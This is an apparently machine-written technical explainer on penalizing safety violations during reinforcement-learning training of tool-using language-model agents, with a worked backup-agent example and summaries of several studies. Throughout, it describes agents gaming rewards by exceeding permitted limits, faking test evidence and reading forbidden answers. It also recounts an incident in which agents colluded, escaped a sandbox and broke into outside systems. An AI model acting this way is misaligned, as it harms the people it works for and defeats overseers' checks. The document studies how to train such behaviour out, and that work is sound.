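# Step-level and trajectory-level safety penalties in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

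## How a tool-using agent is trained, and where a safety penalty attaches

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of the text it writes can trigger actions such as running a command, deleting a file or sending an email. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

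The score usually measures whether the agent completed the task. An agent can complete a task and still do damage along the way. To discourage this, a trainer can subtract part of the score when damage occurs, which is called a safety penalty. The trainer can subtract it once for the whole attempt, as a trajectory-level penalty, or separately for each harmful tool call, as a step-level penalty. The two kinds of penalty teach the model different things and can fail in different ways.

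### From instruction to final answer

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent starts with an instruction. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and then an action, typically a tool call that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The tool's reply comes back as text, and the model's input for the next turn includes the instruction and the whole history of calls and replies. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit, which was 100 turns in the paper's training runs.

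A tool call is only text. In the training set-up of *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), software watches the model's output for a special marker that signals a call. When the marker appears, the model stops generating, and the software passes the tool's name and arguments to a separate service, which runs the code and returns the result. A rule can therefore inspect a harmful call, and even block it, before it runs. Whether to penalize the agent for a blocked call is a separate question.

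An episode is one run from the instruction to the final answer or cut-off, and each turn within it is a step. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's text, its tool calls and the tools' replies during the episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that agent episodes typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

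An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. A company's nightly backup keeps failing because the disk is full, and a maintenance agent gets the instruction to make it finish. The agent can run shell commands, move files to an archive, change access settings and upload files, and it needs about 20 calls. Three rules apply to it:

- It must not delete records that are not yet in the archive.
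- It must not widen its own permissions.
- It must not send customer data outside the company.

A compliant agent might look at what is filling the disk, find months of old logs, copy them to the archive, check the copies, delete the originals and restart the backup. Each rule blocks a quicker method. The agent could delete the largest folder without checking the archive, grant itself administrator rights and take space from another team's volume, or send the backup to an outside storage account. Each of these would also finish the backup. All numbers given for this agent are illustrative.

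### Why the training happens in a sandbox

That agent should be trained in a sandbox, not on the company's real disk. A sandbox is an isolated environment that is close enough to a real machine to run ordinary software and that the trainer can throw away afterwards. In the coding tasks of *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bug description and a copy of the code, then runs commands and edits files over many turns in one sandbox. When it stops, the trainer applies its changes in a second, clean sandbox, where tests determine the reward.

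Isolation matters during training because reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it try things, including things nobody planned for. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, requires a sandbox for any web agent whose actions have real side effects, because the agent could repeat an irreversible action "ten thousand times at 3 a.m." It allows the agent to act on a live system only in production, with limits on scope and rate and a human to confirm risky actions.

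There are also more mundane reasons for sandboxing agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains its agents. One unit of the platform, nearly 160 machines, serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. The platform treats everything an agent runs as untrustworthy, because agents corrupt file systems, use up resources and interfere with other jobs on the same machine. The sandboxes also keep state, so an edited file stays edited and later commands see the effects of earlier ones. In the backup agent's sandbox, records the agent deleted at call 7 would likewise still be missing at call 20, when they are first needed.

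A sandbox also gives the trainer violations to learn from. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) builds training environments in which the instructions forbid certain actions but the tools still carry them out. The agent can break a rule, but it cannot use its tools to change the rule or the check that records the violation. If the environment blocked every forbidden action, the agent would not learn what breaking the rule could earn, and the trainer would not see whether the agent refrains when nothing stops it.

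Isolation can fail. Shen cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents exploited infrastructure vulnerabilities to get around network isolation and reach third-party systems. For some jobs, a faithful sandbox hardly exists. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) is aimed at agents that phone banks on a customer's behalf, where every attempt is a real call to a real person. Its experiments use stand-ins, such as system-administration tasks and a shell benchmark, and Li and Shi claim only that the principles will transfer.

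### What training does with a finished episode

Training repeats three stages, which Huang and colleagues call rollout, reward computation and policy update. First, the current model works through many tasks in sandboxes. Software then scores each trajectory, for instance by running tests. Finally, an algorithm changes the model's parameters according to the scores.

That last stage, the update, makes each token in a trajectory somewhat more or less likely in the same context. The direction depends on a baseline, roughly the score one would expect this model to get on this task. Tokens become more likely if the episode beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short. The advantage is the episode's score minus the baseline. The baseline matters because a raw score carries little information alone. If the model always completes a task, a reward of 1 on that task is no reason to change anything.

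Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheap way of getting the baseline, called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The trainer samples a group of $G$ episodes for the same task and compares each with the rest. If episode $i$ earned reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread (the standard deviation). Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each maths question. Yin and colleagues, whose episodes are much longer, sampled 16.

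Suppose the backup agent runs four episodes and earns a task reward of 1 if the backup finishes and 0 if it doesn't. Episode A finishes by the rules. Episode B finishes because the agent deleted unarchived records at call 7. Episodes C and D fail. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives A and B an advantage of +1 each, and C and D −1 each. The basic reason task reward misleads is that A and B get the same advantage even though the agent broke the rules in B.

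The next step, assigning advantages to tokens, matters most for penalties. GRPO normally gives every token of a trajectory the same advantage. Shao and colleagues defined it that way for single answers, and Yin and colleagues apply one advantage to every token the model generated across all turns of an agent's episode. The trajectory also contains the tools' replies, but trainers mask them out of the update because the model didn't write them, as in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026). In episode B, then, the call that deleted the records gets +1, and so does the harmless call that listed the disk's contents. When an episode fails, correct calls can get the same penalty as the mistake, as in Zhang's example of a single wrong tool call at turn 3 followed by dozens of correct ones.

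Other methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), train a second network to estimate the future reward at each token, so that each token can have its own advantage. Shao and colleagues dropped that network because it is typically about as large as the model itself, and because accurate estimates at earlier tokens are hard to learn when the reward arrives only at the last one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if every episode in a GRPO group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, regardless of how many episodes were wrong. Li and Shi build their argument on this property. On a hard task, whole groups fail early in training and whole groups succeed late in training, and in both cases task reward provides no training signal. If four backup episodes all finish, one of them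 by deleting records, task reward alone produces no learning. Penalizing that one episode makes the rewards differ, so the group provides a training signal about the deletion.

### Two ways to write the penalty

Write $\tau$ for a trajectory and $\lambda$ for the penalty weight, meaning how much reward one violation costs. A violation is an action or outcome that breaks a rule applying to the task. The trajectory-level form is

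$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ contains a violation}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if there was any violation and 0 if there was none. Shen trains with this form and $\lambda = 1$. The check covers the whole history of the episode, so a later repair does not erase an earlier breach: an agent that publishes a result on outdated evidence and then renews the evidence has still violated.

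For the step-level form, let $v_t$ be 1 if call $t$ violates a rule and 0 otherwise, over the $T$ calls of the episode:

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t$$

The obvious difference is that the step-level form penalizes each violation, while the trajectory-level form penalizes the whole run once. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the backup agent finishes the job, for a reward of 1, but deletes unarchived records in three separate calls. Its total is 1 − 1 = 0 under the trajectory-level form and 1 − 3 = −2 under the step-level form.

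The less obvious difference is which tokens receive the penalty, and the formulas don't specify this. In the earlier group of four, episode B broke a rule once, so both forms give it the same total. With the penalty, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and B's advantage drops from +1 to about −0.58. If the trainer feeds those totals to GRPO in the ordinary way, all of B's tokens get −0.58, including those of the 19 calls that broke no rule, even though software found the violation by looking at call 7 alone. Summing over calls produces a step-level penalty only if the trainer also assigns each deduction to the call that caused it.

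### What the detector examines, and who pays

People often conflate two questions, both in papers and in conversation. The first is whether the detector that flags violations examines one call or the history. The second is about credit assignment, or working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result, and asks whether the penalty should fall on one call or on all of them.

Li and Shi judge and penalize each action separately. They apply a fixed set of rules to the action and the state of the environment just before it, and a violation puts $-\lambda$ on that action's tokens only. They normalize these penalties separately from the task reward before combining the two, so that the task reward doesn't overwhelm penalties that appear in only a few places. The judgment can still depend on earlier events, because the state can record them, such as whether the agent has already completed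 a required check.

The detector in *Sandboxed Coding Agents* also works call by call, but the penalty is trajectory-level in its effect on the model because a single reward governs all the generated tokens. Software counts malformed calls, uses of forbidden tools, attempts to get at the reference answer and persistent shell errors. It divides the count by one plus the number of calls and subtracts a weighted version of that ratio from the reward for the trajectory.

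Shen's detector checks the whole history, and the penalty applies to the reward for the whole episode. The detector needs the history because some of the rules limit totals, such as an allowance of service calls that an agent could exceed by spreading its use over several accounts. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also works at the level of the whole episode, but its detector is a model that compares full trajectories, and the model's score goes into a single reward for each trajectory. Because this judge sees the full trajectory, it can rank an agent that refused early above one that gave up late, which a rule about a single call could not do.

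In the remaining combination, the trainer examines the history and penalizes one call. After the backup agent finishes, a check of the final state might show that records are missing from both the disk and the archive. The trainer could then search the log for the command that removed them and penalize only that command. The command is harder to identify when the damage appears many calls later.

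A trainer can also run several detectors together. *SENTINEL* (2026) combines a check of the environment's final state with an action-level check on intermediate calls, such as whether the agent respected a constraint before it changed anything.

There are also intermediate ways to assign credit. Shao and colleagues tried a version of GRPO with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones. If the backup agent's trainer used that scheme, a penalty at call 7 would apply to calls 1 to 7 but not to calls 8 to 20. That might be fair if the agent spent calls 3 to 6 preparing the deletion, but not if it spent them checking the archive.

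Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) report describes another arrangement, for malformed tool calls and formatting errors. Software flags the tokens of the faulty call. If the episode has a negative advantage, the flagged tokens get a larger negative advantage than the rest. If the episode has a positive advantage, their advantage is set to zero. Applied to episode B under task reward alone, this rule would stop training from reinforcing the deletion but would never lower the deletion's probability. That may be enough for a misplaced bracket, but it looks too weak for destroyed records, and a trainer who knew only that the method "penalizes bad calls" wouldn't notice the weakness.

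### The order of the decisions

The trainer of the backup agent should first train it on task reward alone to see what it does, because a penalty is worth designing only against behavior that training produces. The trainer then has to choose whether to penalize the whole episode or only the offending call, and decide what counts as an offense. For example, the trainer must decide whether to penalize the agent for issuing a deletion command that the file system refused, so that nothing was lost.

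Some harms are harder to trace to a single call. A deletion at call 4 may do no visible harm until a restore fails at call 18, and the trainer needs some way to connect the two. In other cases, no single call is at fault. The agent may be allowed to copy customer records into a working folder and to sync that folder to an outside contractor, but doing both causes harm. It makes sense to set the penalty weight, or to combine step-level and trajectory-level penalties, only after considering these cases. The last task is to test the trained agent, including on violations the detector cannot catch, because an agent that has learned to break the rules undetected can earn the same reward as one that has stopped breaking them.

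## What an agent learns when only task success is rewarded

Suppose the backup agent is first trained on task reward alone, scored 1 or 0 as before. The agent can free up disk space the compliant way, by archiving old logs before deleting them, but this is slow and some runs hit the turn limit. It can also delete the largest folder without checking the archive. If the backup finishes 60% of the time with the first method and 95% with the second (illustrative figures), the average rewards are 0.60 and 0.95, so training pushes the agent towards deleting without checking.

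The company asked for a finished backup, and the reward correctly measures whether it got one. The company also wanted to keep its records, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it did, and a more accurate test of whether the backup finished wouldn't fix this.

### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose the untrained agent deletes unarchived records in 10% of its episodes. Over 200 episodes, it archives in 180 and finishes the backup in 108 of those, and it deletes in 20 and finishes the backup in 19 of those. The average reward is 127/200, or 0.635. On average, deleting earns 0.315 more than this baseline and archiving earns 0.035 less. The successful archiving episodes still get positive advantages, but the negative advantages of the 72 failed ones outweigh them.

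A simplified model treats the whole episode as one choice between the two routes and ignores GRPO's division by the spread. If $p$ is the current probability of deleting, the average push on the agent's preference for deleting (its log-odds) is proportional to

$$0.35 \cdot p(1-p)$$

where 0.35 is the gap between the two success rates. At $p$ = 1% this comes to about 0.0035. At 50% it is 0.0875, roughly 25 times stronger. A shortcut can therefore stay rare for a long stretch of training and then spread quickly. If the agent never tries deleting at all, the push is zero, because training can only reinforce what the agent happens to do.

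The incentive to delete would disappear if the archiving route improved until it also succeeded 95% of the time. That could happen, but as the agent deletes more often, it practices archiving in fewer episodes, so the compliant route has less chance to catch up. Writing "do not delete unarchived records" in the instructions may lower the starting value of $p$, but it doesn't change the 0.35.

### Tasks where breaking a rule pays

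Shen's *Shortcuts and Boundaries* is the most direct test of whether the same thing happens to a real model that has read the rules. Shen builds tasks that meet two conditions:

- Compliant completion is possible. Some sequence of permitted actions reaches the task's goal and earns at least a baseline score.
- Some violation pays more than any compliant run. The best reward available to a rule-breaking trajectory is strictly higher than the best reward available to a compliant one.

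In symbols, the requirement that a violation pays is

$$\max_{\tau\ \text{compliant}} R_{\text{task}}(\tau) \;<\; \max_{\tau\ \text{violating}} R_{\text{task}}(\tau)$$

The trainer can learn little from an agent's violations if the agent has no way to succeed within the rules. If breaking the rules doesn't earn more reward, a violation might just be a mistake. Shen checks for both problems by running two example trajectories through the same tools the agent will use. One completes the task within the rules. The other breaks a rule and earns more than the maximum compliant reward, or more than a proven upper limit on it where the exact maximum is hard to compute.

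Shen then counts what the paper calls certified profitable violations, episodes that broke a rule and scored above that compliant limit. This narrow measure would never count the backup agent's deletions, because a compliant run can also earn the full reward of 1 and deleting only earns it more often. Many real shortcuts are probably like this, so the paper's conditions are sufficient for the problem but not necessary.

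The experiments use eight task families. In the API family, the agent completes computing jobs locally or by sending requests to an outside service, and the instructions limit how many requests it may send. In the Allocation family, the agent distributes a limited resource over several periods and can spend more than it is authorized to. In the Validation family, the agent repairs software and publishes test evidence, and it can alter the checks or attach an old passing report. A language model writes the story for each task, while fixed code determines what the tools do and what counts as a violation.

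Many tasks also come in two versions with the same jobs, tools and scoring, but one gives the agent a larger allowance for the outside service. The same heavy use is then a violation in the restricted version and permitted in the other, so Shen can see whether an agent has learned to respect the limit or only to use the service less.

### What training did to the violation rate

Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. One copy learned from task reward alone, and another from task reward with the trajectory-level penalty given earlier, at $\lambda = 1$. How large the penalty must be depends on how much the agent gains from the violation. The instructions stated the rules in both training and testing. Each figure below for the restricted API task comes from 48 attempts, two on each of 24 tasks. The last row comes from the same tasks with the larger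 allowance. Real work is the value of the jobs the agent actually completed, where 1 means full value.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

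Every copy reached the task's minimum goal in all 48 restricted attempts, so the agent trained on task reward never needed to break the limit to succeed. It broke the limit to produce more, and the extra output was genuine. It also did better with the larger allowance, which permitted its heavy use of the service. A developer who tracked only the amount of correct work would have seen steady improvement.

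The penalized copy produced less output than the unpenalized one. Under the restricted allowance this is partly unavoidable, because some of the unpenalized copy's 0.908 came from requests it had no permission to make. The comparison is fairer under the larger allowance, where the penalized copy scored 0.965 against 0.999, about 3 points lower. The penalized copy also hadn't simply learned to make fewer requests. With the larger allowance, it made more requests than the restricted one permits in 93.8% of attempts, against 68.8% for the untrained model. In one pair of runs, it sent 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the loose one, and real work rose from 0.708 to 1.000.

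The 0% comes from only 48 attempts, so a true rate as high as about 6% is still plausible. The penalized agent also committed four violations that earned no more than compliance would have.

Li and Shi found a similar pattern in their own tasks, which had rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke these rules in nearly every episode.

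### Violations the untrained model never showed

Training on task reward also produced violations in cases where the untrained model had shown none. Shen selected nine API cases on which the untrained model had committed no violations in four attempts each. After training, the agent committed violations in 32 of 36 attempts on these cases, all of them profitable. Selecting cases this way understates the untrained model's violation rate, but by far too little to explain a rise to 89%. On a separate set of 12 clean cases, violations rose from 0 to 21 in 24 attempts.

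This matters to a trainer who decides whether to add a penalty by testing the untrained model for bad behavior. A few clean runs show that the shortcut is uncommon, but the $p(1-p)$ model above suggests that an uncommon shortcut with a large payoff can still become the agent's main behavior.

### When only a quarter of the tasks conflict with the rules

Real training data mixes tasks where breaking a rule increases reward with many where it doesn't, and these ordinary tasks might make an agent less likely to learn to break rules. Shen tested this by varying the share of restricted tasks in training. With equal amounts of training, the agent trained on 25% restricted tasks committed violations that increased its reward in 18.8% of restricted API attempts, compared with 81.3% for the agent trained only on restricted tasks.

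In these runs, diluting the restricted tasks delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. When Shen kept training on the 25% mixture, the rate of profitable violations reached 97.9% on the API task (47 of 48) and 83.3% on Allocation after 128 updates. The whole run used 2,048 episodes, which is small by industry standards. At that point, the agent's work with the larger allowance scored a perfect 1.000. The mixtures with about 50% and 100% restricted tasks ended at 95.8% on the API task, but those runs had different lengths, so the final figures don't show that fewer conflicts are worse.

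One plausible reason is that the ordinary tasks, with their larger allowance, permitted heavy use of the outside service and rewarded it. An agent that pays little attention to the stated limit could learn to send more requests in those tasks and do the same in the restricted ones. Ordinary tasks unrelated to the service might reduce this effect more, though the paper's mixtures don't settle that.

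### Higher scores, fewer repairs

In the API task the reward tracks real output, but in the Validation task it tracks the published test report, which the agent can influence without fixing the software. Training on task reward raised the reported score almost to its maximum, while actual repair progress fell from 0.926 to 0.208 in the version with looser rules and ended at 0.072 in the restricted version. Restricted attempts with a profitable violation rose from 1 in 48 to all 48.

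Two different faults lead to violations. The score on the API task is accurate but leaves out a rule, while the score on Validation is easy to fake. A better test of whether the software works would remove most of the incentive for violations on Validation but would not help on the API task. The penalty helped on both tasks. On Validation, the penalized agent committed no violations in 48 restricted attempts, and its repair score was 0.808.

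*SENTINEL* uses a stricter outcome check. An episode earns the main reward only if the environment's final database and the agent's final message to the user are both correct. This is hard to fake, but an agent could still skip a required confirmation, make the right change and pass both checks. The method therefore adds the checks on intermediate calls mentioned earlier, partly to reduce such shortcuts.

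### Adding the penalty late

Shen tested whether the penalty can correct an agent already trained on task reward by continuing its training with and without the penalty. On the API task, the agent committed violations in 44 of 48 restricted attempts without the penalty and in 34 with it. On Allocation, the figures were 43 and 31. The penalty did little harm to performance on permitted work, and on Allocation that performance improved.

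Still, 34 of 48 is 71%, compared with 8% when the penalty was present from the start. The two experiments used different test sets and may have involved different amounts of training, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much harder it is to remove a habit than to prevent one. But it is so large that I would expect most of it to remain in a cleaner comparison. The way GRPO works is a likely reason for the gap. Suppose an agent commits a violation in 90% of episodes and the trainer samples eight episodes per task. In about 43% of the groups, all eight episodes contain a violation, so they all lose the same amount and their advantages don't change, however large the penalty is.

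### What carries over to new tasks

Agents carried the habits they learned in training over to new tasks, whether they were trained on task reward or with the penalty. Shen tested the API agents on 24 new tasks with new request limits and reworded rules. In 288 attempts under limits of various sizes, the untrained model committed 10 profitable violations, the agent trained on task reward committed 135, and the penalized agent committed 1.

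A harder test used release workflows, which neither agent had seen in training. In these workflows, the owner changes the validation rule or revokes an approval partway through, and the agent must get fresh evidence before it publishes. All the agents did the full work on all 32 tasks. The untrained model finished without a violation in 67.2% of attempts, the agent trained on task reward in 53.1% and the penalized agent in 89.1%. So training on resource limits alone made the agent worse at respecting approvals, and the penalty made it better. When Shen combined changing evidence with changing permissions, the effect shrank, and the rates were 42.2%, 45.3% and 56.3%, respectively.

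Shen also ran the agents on outside benchmarks. In one saved run on BaitBench, a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the agent trained on task reward left the forbidden test answers among its model's inputs. The prediction error fell below $10^{-14}$, and the predictions failed once Shen hid the answers. The paper does not report how often this happened across the benchmark.

These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, trained once for each condition, so another training run might give different numbers. Shen notes that stronger models may start out safer, and that whether the harm from task reward grows with model size is untested. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives some reason for caution about generalizing across models. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that Qwen models learned to use them very slowly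 under reinforcement learning unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. When it instead fine-tuned models on examples, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models spread the habit to new problems much more readily.

The two results are compatible because the violations differ in how easily an agent finds them. An agent in the API task breaks the rule by sending one more request of a kind it already sends, so it will find the violation by chance early in training. A coding exploit usually requires a specific approach that the agent may never try.

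### Learning to act for the wrong reason

Task reward can also teach an agent to make unnecessary tool calls that break no rule. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web-index label, to every factual question, then put the same cue on mathematics problems.

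With the web-index tag, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 0.9% without it. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without) because the agent could ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so a reward for correct answers did little to discourage searching. When the cue was an instruction about answer format, however, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, a larger drop than the 9.5-point rise in searches could explain alone.

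Adding cues that hinted at Python to the mathematics problems didn't produce a matching rise in needless Python calls. During training, the agent had improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had barely improved on mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. That fits their results, but they compare just two tools, which also differ in other ways. The cue's meaning mattered too, since cues that hinted at Python raised needless searches on the factual questions by at most 3.5 points.

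The effect of the answer-format cue also depended on the strength of the association. It was clear when at least 80% of the cued training examples went with search, and it largely vanished at 70%. In Shen's experiments, a 25% share of conflict tasks was enough. The difference makes sense because a violation in Shen's tasks earns extra reward every time it works, whereas a needless search earns none and is reinforced only through its association with useful searches.

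Yang and colleagues removed the habit by having another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 for each unnecessary one. The cue's effect fell to 0.3 points or less, with no general loss of accuracy. Although the model judges each call separately, the formula adds the deductions into a single total for the episode. The experiments ran for only 30 training steps, with one run per condition.

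### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to pass their tests, so the incident resembles the shortcuts above on a much larger scale, but the resemblance doesn't show that task reward caused it.

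OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of an earlier training run for the model chiefly responsible for the incident. Agents in that run increasingly probed their environments for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced the behavior, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did later. In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent asked to recreate a program got hold of the original through a flaw in the test set-up, copied it and earned a positive reward.

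But the attack itself happened during an evaluation, under unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products and let some agents work for far longer than its products allow. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Agents that were supposed to be isolated also found a way to exchange messages and drew one another into the attack. The investigators didn't examine the earlier training incidents, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's account of training.

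OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same kind of test could drop more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public products. The test conditions therefore strongly affected the behavior, whatever the model had learned in training. To attribute the attack to task reward, a developer would need a comparison like Shen's, between copies of the model that were and weren't rewarded for such behavior, on the same impossible tasks.

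## Penalizing the whole episode

Shen used the simplest kind of trajectory-level penalty. The backup agent runs without interruption until the episode ends. The detector then checks the log of tool calls and compares the final disk with the archive. If it finds any violation, the trainer subtracts λ once from the task reward, and GRPO uses the result to compute one advantage for the whole episode.

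The detector should examine both the log and the final state, because each can miss harm that the other reveals. An agent that grants itself administrator rights at call 3 and gives them up at call 19 leaves a clean final state. A deletion inside a script that the agent wrote earlier may look harmless in the log, but comparing the final state with the archive reveals the missing records. The trainer then knows that the episode caused harm but not which call caused it. Applying a trajectory-level penalty requires no more information than that, which is its main practical advantage.

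### How large the penalty has to be

In the running example, deleting without checking finishes the backup 95% of the time and archiving finishes it 60% of the time. Let $d$ be the chance that the detector catches a deletion. Deleting then earns $0.95 - \lambda d$ on average, and training favors archiving only if

$$\lambda d > 0.35$$

λ must exceed 0.35 if the detector is perfect, 0.70 if it catches half the deletions, and 3.5 if it catches one in ten.

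False alarms raise the required penalty further. If the detector also flags a share $f$ of the clean archiving episodes, the condition becomes $\lambda (d - f) > 0.35$. A detector that catches half the deletions and wrongly flags a tenth of the clean episodes needs λ above 0.875. If it flags both kinds of episode equally often, no value of λ is large enough.

The gain from deleting also varies between tasks. On a machine with a slow archive, the compliant route might finish only 10% of the time, which makes the gain 0.85. A λ of 0.5 would not deter deletion there, even though it does on other tasks. The gain can't exceed 1 because the task reward never does, so any λ above $1/d$ deters deletion on every task.

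A very large λ can lead the agent to do nothing, which avoids the penalty and gives a reward of 0. Suppose a careful attempt accidentally breaks a rule in 10% of episodes. If attempts succeed 60% of the time, trying has a higher expected reward than doing nothing until λ reaches 6. On a hard task where attempts succeed only 5% of the time, doing nothing is better once λ exceeds 0.5. The same λ can therefore be too small to deter violations on a task where breaking the rule is tempting and too large for a difficult task.

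### One group of four episodes

If D in the earlier backup example also deleted unarchived records before failing, the four episodes' rewards would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, given λ = 1 and a perfect detector.

| Episode | Backup finished | Unsafe deletion | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | +1.41 |
| B | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
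| D | no | yes | −1 | −1.41 |

Training neither encourages nor discourages the deletion in episode B, because the reward for finishing the job exactly offsets the penalty for the deletion, which leaves B's total at the average. In episode D, the deletion gets −1.41, but so does every harmless call the agent made in that episode.

Raising λ to 10 is an imperfect fix. The rewards become 1, −9, 0 and −10, and the advantages become +1.09, −0.90, +0.90 and −1.09. Training now discourages the deletion in B, but it encourages C, which failed, almost as strongly as A, which succeeded. From this group, the agent learns mostly to avoid violations and little about finishing backups.

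The misplaced blame mostly cancels over time. Suppose all four agents begin by listing the disk's contents. With λ = 1, that call gets +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which add up to zero. The deletion appears only in B and D, and its pushes add up to −1.41. Some other harmless call that happens to appear only in D is unlucky this time, but in later groups it will turn up in successful episodes too. A call with no bearing on the result is as likely to appear in good episodes as in bad ones, so its pushes tend to cancel while those on the deletion keep accumulating. (GRPO's division by the spread makes this approximate.)

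Canceling takes episodes, though, and a rough calculation shows how many. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the agent deletes, $\Delta$ the average reward that deleting now loses, and $\sigma$ the spread of episode rewards, about 0.5 here. Over $N$ episodes, the push against deletion adds up to about $N p(1-p)\Delta$. Luck in the rest of the episode adds noise of about $\sigma\sqrt{N p(1-p)}$. The push is twice the noise when

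$$N \approx \frac{4\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}$$

| | Agent deletes in 10% of episodes | Agent deletes in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 ($\Delta$ = 0.15) | about 490 episodes | about 4,500 episodes |
| λ = 1 ($\Delta$ = 0.65) | about 26 episodes | about 240 episodes |

A λ of 0.5 is above the threshold, so training moves in the right direction, but it needs nearly 19 times as many episodes as with a λ of 1. A detector that catches only half the deletions at λ = 1 also leaves $\Delta$ at 0.15, and training is about as slow. Shen's full 2,048-episode run would be too short for the slowest of these cases. The calculation assumes that training repeats a single task. Real training spreads its episodes over many tasks, although what the agent learns on one can help on others.

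Some of the blame on harmless steps doesn't cancel out. If the agent nearly always measures the largest folder just before deleting it, training also makes the measuring call less likely, even though a compliant agent needs the same information. Training can correct this only if the agent sometimes measures the folder and then archives it.

### The same step, rewarded and penalized

In *SALT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for agents trained on task reward. Episodes for the same task often share steps, and a shared step can get a positive advantage in one episode and a negative one in another, as the disk listing does in A and D. They argue that the conflicting updates make training unstable.

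Their remedy averages the advantages of matching steps across a group of episodes. Two steps match if they have the same action and result and follow the same last few actions and replies. Steps that appear in only one episode keep their own advantage. In the four backup episodes, the disk listing would get an advantage of 0 everywhere. If B and D deleted the same folder after the same recent steps, both deletions would get about −0.71, so the deletion in the successful episode would now count against the agent. D's unmatched harmless calls would still get −1.41.

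Averaging matters because the matching does not require steps to have identical text and history. It looks back only three steps in the main experiments, and in one benchmark it accepts steps with similar meanings, so what is learned from one episode can affect similar steps in another. If two steps and everything before them were identical word for word, averaging would change almost nothing, because updates to the same text in the same context add up anyway.

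Li and colleagues tested the method on task success, without safety rules. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, it raised GRPO's success rate from 81.8% to 85.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 77.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With another group-based algorithm on a shopping benchmark, the larger model did slightly worse with the method, falling from 76.8% to 75.2%. In groups of only four episodes, ordinary GRPO did slightly better than GRPO with averaging. The evidence that conflicting advantages do damage is therefore indirect. It comes from the gains after averaging, some of which are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

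### After the first violation

If the formula deducts λ only once per episode, it doesn't discourage further violations after the first. Suppose the backup agent deletes unarchived records at call 4, which triggers the deduction. If granting itself administrator rights would now raise its chance of finishing from 60% to 95%, this second violation would add 0.35 to its expected reward with no further deduction. For the rest of the episode, the incentives are the same as under task reward alone. Because the agent's input includes its own earlier calls, it could learn to respect the rules until it breaks one and then ignore them.

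This argument rests on arithmetic, and its importance depends on how often the agent commits a first violation. An agent that rarely does so gets little training in how to act afterward. The flat spot is more worrying early in training, when violations are common, and on tasks where a first violation is easy to commit by accident.

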